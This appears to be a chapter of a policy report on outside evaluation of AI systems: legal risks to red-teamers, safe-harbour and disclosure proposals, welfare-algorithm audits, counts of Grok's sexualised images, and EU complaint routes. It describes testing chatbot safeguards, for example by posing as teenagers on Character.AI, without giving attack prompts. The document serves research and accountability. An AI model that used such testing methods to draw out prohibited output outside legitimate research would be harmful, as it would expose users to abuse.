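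Some tests are illegal whatever their purpose. In many countries, a researcher who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children commits a crime, even with the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create legal exceptions.

### Copyright law and the failed exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical protections that control access to copyrighted works. AI researchers worried that it might apply to a model's safeguards or account controls. Companies can sue under it, and wilful violations for financial gain can be crimes.

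Every three years the US government considers exemptions from the DMCA's anti-hacking rules. Supporters must show that the conditions for an exemption are more likely than not to be met (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Security researchers already had an exemption. AI researchers asked for one to cover "trustworthiness" research, which included tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

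Supporters of the request included the Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which campaigns for legal protection of security research. In a letter to the Copyright Office, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said they feared legal action. They added that the Office had not required lawsuits as proof of harm when it considered related exemptions. NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, also supported protection for this research.

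The government refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, concluded that the harm came from companies' control over their platforms and not from Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official, Suzy Wilson, who said the decision was not a judgment on the research.

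The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the Office's reasoning helps researchers, because it confirmed that common methods of AI trustworthiness research do not violate Section 1201. Researchers facing a copyright claim could cite that reasoning, but courts may disagree with it, and it does not protect them from account suspension or a breach-of-contract claim. Supporters of an exemption can try again in the next rulemaking round, due to finish in 2027.

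### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The best-known lawsuits over research done without a company's permission concern social media. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech and disinformation. X said CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service and run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X's lawyer said the company may have lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising revenue, according to Courthouse News.

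A federal court in California dismissed X's claims against CCDH in March 2024, and X appealed. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024) reports that X says it brought ordinary contract claims for economic losses, and that the court wrongly treated them as a defamation case. Civil liberties groups supporting CCDH, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and EFF, argue that X is using contract law to punish criticism.

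The difference matters because a company that sues for defamation in the US has to show that the criticism was false. If X could recover lost advertising revenue through a contract claim, researchers might have to pay for losses caused by an accurate report.

The appeal judges seemed to share this concern. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge at the hearing questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling has been reported since.

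X also sued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in several courts. Media Matters waited 15 months before trying to bring the cases together in San Francisco, where X's terms required such disputes to be heard. According to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025), appeal judges suggested this might have been too long. A non-profit facing a lawsuit should immediately check which court the company's terms name.

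Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can keep a small organisation in court for years. By November 2023, more than 100 researchers had said they stopped studying X because they feared being sued, according to a news report cited by Longpre and colleagues.

### The US entry bans

Governments may also act against researchers. In December 2025 the US announced entry bans on CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, accusing them of promoting censorship or unfair regulation of US technology companies. The others were the two leaders of the German non-profit HateAid, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

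Ahmed was a permanent resident of the US, so he faced detention and deportation. He sued, and a judge temporarily prevented the government from detaining him.

In July 2026 another judge, James Boasberg, blocked the policy behind such measures in a case brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Boasberg found the policy probably violated the free speech rights of non-citizen researchers in the US. They could reasonably fear for their immigration status just for working on content moderation.

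Ahmed nevertheless lost his own case on 8 September. *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Loretta Preska thought he might well have valid claims, but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept his protection from detention for five business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked her to extend that protection, according to its *We will not be silenced* (2026).

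These cases are about campaigning on social media, but CCDH also investigates AI systems, including Grok. A researcher who isn't a US citizen and lives in the US or plans to travel there should get immigration advice before publishing similar work. An AI company's promise not to sue wouldn't protect the researcher's immigration status.

### Reducing the risk

Researchers can design studies to avoid many legal problems. If they are studying a model rather than a company's product, they may be able to run an open-weight model on their own computers, without an account that a company could suspend, though some licences restrict how they may use it. For studies of public posts in the EU, the Digital Services Act's public-data route may make scraping unnecessary.

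When they have to test the product itself, a few precautions help:

- Save a dated copy of the terms, and ask the company in writing about any test that they seem to prohibit.
- Write down the purpose, methods and limits before starting. A university should involve its ethics board and lawyers, and a small non-profit can look for a legal clinic.
- Use accounts that the team controls, and keep them separate from accounts it needs for other work. Never borrow a login or return under a new name after a ban.
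- Send no more queries than the study needs, and don't interfere with the service.
- Stop if another person's data appears, and tell the company immediately.
- Publish enough for readers to check the result, but leave out working instructions for causing harm.

These steps make it easier to show good faith and give a lawyer evidence to use if the company complains, but they don't guarantee protection.

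### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account suspension. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both protections for research into traditional security flaws and into anything a company's usage policy bars the model from producing.

In the legal half, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for testing and disclosure, though prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. The company treats the research as authorised under computer misuse law, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sues, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The company must not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves.

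The technical half deals with suspended accounts. One option is for the company to partner with universities, public bodies or non-profits that approve researchers in advance. Each partner would have its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse to the partner responsible. The University of Michigan has acted as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data. But an AI company could choose only a few friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues want a public research programme to help select them. The other option is an independent appeal after a suspension, with clear criteria, a deadline and a duty to restore the account if the research was legitimate.

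Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would pretend to be researchers by saying that protection would depend on people's conduct. Anyone who stole data, broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection, and the company could still sue them.

This reply is convincing for legal protection, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less convincing for suspensions, because a criminal could do serious damage during an appeal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two groups apart is difficult. The risk has grown since 2024 because some models can now develop complete software exploits. A sensible compromise would give every good-faith researcher legal protection but require advance approval for tests in the most dangerous areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not for studies of bias or bad consumer advice.

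### What companies and lawmakers did next

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and responded by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the limits unclear. The word "academic" could also exclude journalists and civil society organisations.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

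In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers some of this protection through a promise not to retaliate against evaluators by legal or technical means. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, under which the company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days.

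This covers both halves of the 2024 proposal, but for far fewer people. It protects the evaluators to whom a signatory gives access, so someone who tests a chatbot uninvited probably can't rely on it. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, so a small company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model would normally fall outside it.

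American lawmakers have concentrated on official assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals as of 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The summary mentions no protection for researchers who test systems without permission.

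IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a draft of the original FRONTIER Act that shields licensed verifiers from liability. This protection is imbalanced, because an AI company is much less likely to sue a verifier it has hired than a non-profit that publishes criticism without permission. Lawmakers could add a clause that stops companies from suing or suspending anyone who follows a published set of testing rules. An independent body could decide disputes.

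### Reporting a flaw

Before reporting a flaw, the researcher should repeat the test in new conversations to find out how often it occurs. For the painkiller example, the report could contain these details:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Name of the app, version shown, free account |
| Conditions | 3 to 5 November 2026, in German, memory off |
| Failure | Recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet |
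| Frequency | 12 of 400 runs, so the rate for these questions is probably between 2% and 5% |
| Evidence | Exact questions and full replies |
| Possible harm | A parent gives a child an overdose |
| Who may be able to fix it | The app's maker, or the model's developer if the same error occurs through the API |
| Publication | Planned date, and anything the researcher will leave out |

Longpre and colleagues advise researchers to report a security flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the flaw exposes personal data, researchers should also delete their copies of the data. A researcher who finds the painkiller error should tell the company at once and publish within days to warn parents.

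Finding the right person to tell about a problem can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues say that disclosure procedures, and even the chance of getting a reply, vary widely between companies. If a company doesn't respond, the researcher can report a security flaw to the national cybersecurity agency, or dangerous advice to the relevant consumer or health regulator.

Cybersecurity has a better system for flaws that affect several companies. A researcher can report such a flaw to a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre contacts the companies, helps them agree on a publication date, and can assign the flaw a public reference number.

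A similar centre for AI would be useful because many products share a model, and one attack can work on models from different developers. The researcher who found the painkiller error in one app may not know which other apps use the same model. The centre could ask the model's developer to warn all the companies that use it. It could also set a deadline when the company and the researcher disagree, and publish a record that customers and regulators can search. The centre should accept reports of bias and bad advice too, as the Algorithmic Justice League, a US non-profit, has long recommended for harmful algorithms. It would need good security, since attackers could use a list of unfixed flaws.

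The centre would also have to record fixes differently. A programmer can often remove a software bug completely, but a change to an AI model may only make a failure rarer. If the company reduces the painkiller error from 3% to 0.3% and parents ask 100,000 such questions a week, about 300 answers a week will still be wrong. The centre should therefore publish the failure rate before and after the change, and repeat the test whenever the company updates the model.

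## Assessing effects on people and society

A failure rate measures what a chatbot writes, but it doesn't show whether a parent followed the wrong advice about painkillers or whether a child came to harm. Finding that out requires talking to the people affected, which civil society organisations are often better placed to do than AI laboratories or accounting firms.

### What civil society organisations can and cannot do

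A debt-advice charity or a tenants' union may hear about an AI system's mistakes before the company does, because it meets the people affected. It knows the local law and can tell which wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home. Its staff may speak languages that developers hardly test, as was true of several of the African evaluation projects. It also chooses its own question, unlike a hired assessor. Kahn and Kohli, in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations for Generative AI (and Beyond)*, argue that social impact evaluations need "experiential experts" as well as experts in a field.

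Money is the most obvious limit. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, spent two years investigating welfare algorithms and sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, some of which, such as Ireland, charged for them. Few rights groups could do the same, and many have no statistician.

An organisation's aims can also shape its results. A group that campaigns for a ban has a reason to look for the worst examples and stop when it has enough. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, welcome laws that make companies consult advocates for affected groups, but note that the advocates' own concerns influence what the company hears. The people a charity meets may not be typical either, since most come because something has gone wrong, so their complaints can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

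A group can reduce these problems by writing down its method before it collects data, publishing cases that don't fit its argument, and asking outsiders to review the design. Lighthouse Reports had academics and people from advocacy groups review its test design.

### Who studies social impact now

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the social impact information in 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and in 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results and 3 meant results with enough detail to interpret them. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations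 averaged 2.64.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers found outside papers by searching for these seven subjects and kept mainly peer-reviewed work, but they counted developers' releases even when those releases mentioned none of the seven. A published paper about bias will nearly always score well on bias. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not whether its method is sound.

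Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the conditions of data workers and content moderators. Outside evaluators hardly covered the subject either, because only the developer knows whom it hired and where. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Outside evaluators concentrated on well-known American and Chinese models.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee at a company said that developers run such evaluations if they help sell the product, affect business figures "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but the attitude is consistent with the decline in reporting and supports the case for a legal duty to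 disclose facts that only developers have.

The study left out effects that depend on how people use a product, such as changes in employment or trust. A developer could score 3 on all seven subjects without knowing anything about these effects.

### Why testing outputs is not enough

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Standard tests measure only first-order effects.

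Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about the deadline for registering to vote, and 5% of them, or 5,000 people, get a wrong date. If 40% of those people rely on the answer without checking it, and a tenth of those miss the deadline as a result, 200 people lose their vote. Testing the chatbot's outputs measures only the 5% error rate. Researchers also need usage data to learn how many people ask, and surveys or interviews to learn how many rely on the answer and miss the deadline. If 80% of people rely on the answer instead of 40%, the harm doubles although the error rate stays the same.

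Effects on jobs are even harder to predict from a system's outputs. A chatbot that writes good letters might lead an employer to dismiss clerks, or to give each clerk more letters. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a workplace study in which staff who used generative AI took on more tasks and had more intense, fragmented working days. Somebody who had seen only the system's test scores might have expected it to save staff time. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, a researcher would compare similar offices with and without it, before and after its introduction.

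Health studies have to follow people over time and account for differences between them that existed at the start. If lonely people are more likely to choose a companion chatbot, a simple comparison of users with non-users will make the chatbot appear to cause loneliness that was already there.

Schwartz and Waters have a stake in this argument because they are setting up a forum to run large trials of this kind for paying sponsors. The argument is still right, and a small organisation can apply it without running a large trial.

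### Carrying out an assessment

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), most impact assessments involve identifying and ranking risks, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and publishing the results. Developers usually do this before launch, whereas outside groups that examine a deployed system often start from a complaint.

Suppose a tenants' advice centre hears from several Arabic-speaking clients that the city's chatbot wrongly told them they couldn't claim housing benefit. The centre could proceed as follows.

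1. Define the harm and who bears it. The harm is that eligible tenants don't claim, and it falls on low-income Arabic speakers and their children. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends asking "a risk to who?", because the city might think first of its own reputation.
2. Choose a comparison. The centre puts the same 200 questions to the chatbot in Arabic and in the city's main language. It also puts some of them to the city's telephone staff, because the chatbot may have replaced people who made the same mistakes.
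3. Combine tests with interviews and records. The chatbot wrongly says no to 24 questions in Arabic and six in the main language. Interviews with 30 people who received a wrong answer show what they did next. A freedom-of-information request to the city reveals how many people ask about housing benefit in Arabic.
4. Check the findings. Clients can say whether the test questions sound like theirs, since a formal translation may confuse a chatbot in ways that ordinary speech doesn't. The city gets two weeks to correct errors, and may point out that it has since changed the chatbot.
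5. Estimate the scale. If the chatbot answers 6,000 such questions in Arabic each year from different eligible tenants, a 12% error rate means 720 wrong refusals. If half of the 30 people interviewed never claimed, about 360 tenants a year lose money.

The last figure is uncertain because it rests on only 30 interviews. The true share who never claimed could be about 32% to 68%, which puts the estimate at roughly 230 to 490 tenants, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rate. If the centre found the 30 people among its own clients, the share may also be too high. The centre should publish the range and explain these limits.

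### Welfare scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports got much deeper access to two government systems than outsiders usually get to a commercial chatbot. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with help from Accenture, to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, languages and case workers' comments on people's appearance. Investigators could visit people's homes, and small errors led to cuts in benefits.

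In response to information requests, the city handed over the source code, its own evaluations and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but the code behind some charts it sent accidentally included the records, without names. Lighthouse Reports consulted lawyers and privacy experts, then kept the data under strict security and planned to delete it after publication.

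The reporters tested each characteristic in two ways. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, and then changed only that characteristic for everyone in a copy of the data. In the first test, parents appeared in the top tenth of scores 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the reporters set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents have in common.

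The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Language had a larger effect. When the reporters recorded everyone as having poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man, but the reporters had built the profiles partly from characteristics they already knew raised the score. That figure therefore shows how far disadvantages can add up, but doesn't measure what a typical migrant faces.

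The model also performed poorly. In the city's own evaluation, it found rule-breaking only 50% more often than random selection would. Age was its most important factor, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

Lighthouse Reports never received the records of who had broken the rules, so it could show whom the model flagged, but not whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. The city accepted the general findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors criticised it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The reporters therefore explained a failure that officials had already acted on, but publication gave residents and other cities details they could not have obtained otherwise.

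Amsterdam had tried to avoid such problems with a model that used only 15 factors and did not directly consider sex or ethnicity. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city provided them at once. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals, including the outcomes missing in Rotterdam. The table gives the results for the first version of the model.

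| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people with no problem, share whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among people it flagged, share with no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, no adjustment can make all these measures equal across groups. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

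The city then reweighted the training cases, which removed most of the difference. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the new version wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was not much more reliable than case workers at finding problems. The city shelved the project that November because of its own results. It knew reporters were watching, but nobody can say whether that affected the decision.

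The case workers were biased too. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants seemingly less often than Dutch ones. Assessors would have missed this if they had looked only at the model, and would have judged the new version fair if they had stopped before the pilot.

### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders studied Grok using the images it posted publicly on X. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 of its images for *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Two larger estimates followed, one from the non-profit CCDH and one described in The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

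| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

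The difference between 41% and 65% is too big to be due to chance, because samples this large have a margin of error below one percentage point. The studies counted different things, and The New York Times called its own estimate conservative. A headline that gives only "3 million" can therefore mislead, but even the lowest figure amounts to abuse on a huge scale.

The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH used AI to sort the images and had people check those that seemed to show children, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or establish whether anyone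 had consented.

AI Forensics had some evidence on consent because it had also collected the requests. Its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts and that simple requests were enough to produce the images. This suggests that most of the people pictured hadn't agreed, though it can't prove that for any one image.

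X and xAI did not respond to The New York Times. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, although The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that other users could still digitally undress people. By 13 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, and two days later X announced further restrictions. The researchers' figures probably added to the pressure, but no one can isolate their effect because French prosecutors had begun investigating before AI Forensics published anything, and authorities in Britain, Malaysia, Indonesia and California also acted that month.

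Public access like this is easily lost. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into sexualized images.

### Chatbots as election advisers

Researchers studying chatbots' election advice had to ask the questions themselves. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and checked the replies against official information. About a third of the answers contained factual errors. Microsoft promised improvements, but a second sample about a month later showed little change.

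A more recent test came from the Dutch data protection authority in October 2025, eight days before a general election. It gave four chatbots profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched particular parties, and asked which party suited each voter. In 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. They almost never recommended some smaller parties, even to voters who agreed with those parties completely.

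This design suits a group with little money, because the researchers know the right answer in advance and anybody can repeat the test. It measures consistent bias better than a collection of odd replies would, but it cannot show how many voters asked for advice or changed their vote. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots and called on the companies to prevent this use, but the companies had only eight days to change anything. A group that wants a fix before an election should run its first test several months earlier.

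### Posing as children on a companion chatbot

In 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Adults opened accounts that gave their ages as 13 to 17 and talked to 50 characters for 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. The largest category, with 296, was grooming and sexual exploitation. Others included emotional manipulation and encouragement of violence.

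The testers chose the characters and steered the conversations, so real children may encounter harm much less often, or more often, than in these tests. The groups also decided what counted as harmful. But the study does show that accounts registered to children could reach this material, so the safeguards failed. Without a matching set of adult accounts, it can't show whether children had any extra protection.

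Character.AI replied that the groups had not consulted it or shared their findings in advance, so it could not comment on the study's design. About two months later, it announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. By then it also faced lawsuits from bereaved families and questions from US regulators, which probably mattered more than the study. The company would have found it harder to defend itself with this reply if the groups had shared the transcripts a week before publication.

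### What each kind of access allowed

| Study | Access | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Model, code and training data without outcomes | Which characteristics raised a person's score | Whether the model made more mistakes about some groups |
| Amsterdam | Model and code; the city ran tests on real outcomes | Who was wrongly flagged, before and after a correction | Whether the city's totals were accurate |
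| Grok | Public posts | How common the images were, and whether a fix worked on X | Private use, and consent in individual cases |
| Election advice | Questions to the chatbots | Errors and consistent bias in replies | How many voters asked, and what they did |
| Companion chatbot | Test accounts | That children's accounts could reach harmful content | How often real children did |

Amsterdam's arrangement was a form of remote querying that many companies could also use. Its weakness is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs the analysis. When the city reran some of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce the results, though the differences didn't change the conclusions. A company could use the same arrangement to hide a problem, so an independent body should run the tests.

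### Formal ways to intervene

An organisation without special access can give its evidence to someone with the power to demand more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes several ways to do this under the EU's AI Act.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems. This right does not cover complaints against providers of general-purpose models, so a patients' group, for example, should complain about the chatbot built on the model instead. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a decision.

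Since the amendments of July 2026, the AI Office can also act on complaints about systems it supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the model behind it. It can order the company to explain the system, give access to it and preserve data. A company that resists an investigation risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

A complaint is stronger if its evidence matches the wording of the law. The same amendments ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks this rule if its system's purpose is to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A group should therefore record how simple the requests were, how often they worked, and whether the company acted on earlier reports. Many of the images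 AI Forensics counted may fall outside the ban, because a picture of someone in a bikini doesn't necessarily show intimate parts.

No published decision yet appears to be based on an Article 85 complaint. Complaints under older laws have achieved more. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex in choosing who saw job advertisements. The case relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. The finding was not binding, but it gave the campaigners an official judgment to cite.

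Under Article 77, bodies like that institute can also request documents they need about a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or welfare. The request goes through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. Charities lack this power, but they can bring cases to a body that has it, and each member state publishes a list of these bodies. There is no public example yet of such a request changing a decision, which is unsurprising because most duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027.

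The same delay affects fundamental rights impact assessments. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, will have to describe who could be harmed by a high-risk system before they first use it. The Act doesn't oblige them to consult those people. Who ranks the risks also matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts a Canadian government procedure, in which the project team ranks them, with one in Britain's health service that uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. People who are consulted can still be overruled, as when Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot of the fraud model despite opposition from its council of welfare clients.

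Public authorities will have to enter a summary of these assessments in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. People who receive a significant decision based on a high-risk system will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. An advice centre could help 100 clients ask for explanations, then compare the answers to look for patterns that no single client could see.

Some organisations have a seat on the advisory forum, but it gives them little power. The European Commission appoints its members from industry, civil society and universities. The forum meets at least twice a year and advises on request, but it has no right to examine AI systems. Its opinions may influence guidance, but there is no record of it changing a decision about a particular product.

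The Digital Services Act offers another route by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services each year and publish reports. The Act's preamble encourages them to consult affected groups and civil society but does not oblige them to. Cases in which such consultation changed what a company did are hard to find. The published reports can be more useful. AI Forensics noticed that X's report named generative AI as a significant source of risk without mentioning Grok, and asked the Commission to investigate whether X had assessed Grok properly. The Commission had already ordered X, on 8 January 2026, to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year.

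ChatGPT's search function comes under these duties in January 2027. A group with evidence of harm should send it to OpenAI before the first risk assessment and keep a copy. If OpenAI ignores the evidence in its report, the group can show the Commission that the company knew about it. A group can do this even if it would never qualify for access to OpenAI's data as a research organisation.

### Whether companies fix what outsiders find

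The best-known evidence that public criticism works comes from facial analysis. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photo and found it made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on new versions of the software and added two companies the first study had not named.

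| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first test released better versions within about seven months. In the second test, they made fewer mistakes than Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included. This suggests that naming companies helped, but it isn't proof, because Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photos as the first, so a company could have improved its results on those without making its software equally reliable for everyone.

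More recent cases are less encouraging. A company can improve the product that researchers tested while leaving the same problem elsewhere. When the share of revealing images on X fell in January 2026, AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit ones. Months later, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that the website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The images disappeared after reporters drew attention to them, but X had already said publicly that it prohibited users from making such material.

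Bing Chat's answers barely improved after Microsoft heard about the errors, whereas Character.AI made a drastic change when lawsuits and regulators added to the criticism. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that publicity works best when a fix requires little of the company or when the company also faces a legal threat.

An organisation can discourage superficial fixes by announcing in its first report when it will test again. It should repeat the original questions to measure the change, add new ones in case the company has corrected only the published examples, and check the company's other apps and websites for the same fault.

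## Assessing energy use, water use and pollution

An AI system can also harm people who have never used it. People living beside a data centre may breathe the exhaust from its generators or depend on the river that cools it. Assessors need meter readings, permits and counts of requests to detect these harms, because they can't do so by prompting the model or inspecting its weights. Companies publish few of these records.

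### What to measure

Training a large model takes weeks or months of continuous computing. Each answer afterwards takes little electricity, but a popular product gives answers all day for as long as it is on the market. The servers also draw power while they wait for requests, and cooling them takes more. Engineers express a site's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.10 means the site uses 10% more electricity than its computers do.

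Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. The power stations that supply them evaporate water too, often more than the data centres do, so a figure for the site alone can miss most of the total. The harm also depends on place and season. Taking a million litres from a full river in March does less harm than taking the same amount from a shrinking reservoir in August.

Companies can count the carbon emissions from their electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid, and market-based accounting gives the company credit for the clean electricity it buys. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's averages for 2024 were 345 grams per kilowatt-hour with location-based accounting and 94 with market-based accounting.

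Yearly averages also don't show what time of day a data centre uses electricity. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts at night from gas-fired power stations that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It causes 40 tonnes of emissions an hour, even if its owner has bought the same amount of solar power generated at noon.

On-site gas turbines and diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Unlike carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it is emitted, nitrogen oxides mainly affect people in the region, so an assessor has to measure them locally.

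Making the chips and servers uses energy, water and metals before the system handles any requests. The assessor must decide how many years of use to spread those amounts over.

### One request, one model, one site or the whole industry

A company can answer a question about the environment truthfully without telling people what they wanted to know. For example, a resident who asks how much water a planned data centre will take in August might be told only that a chatbot request uses five drops.

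| Footprint | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One request | How much electricity or water a typical question uses | How many questions people ask |
| One model | The cost of training it and running it for a period | Effects on any particular place |
| One data centre | The demand on the local grid, water supply and air | Which AI products caused it |
| Whole industry | How many power stations and grid connections a country may need | Which company is responsible |

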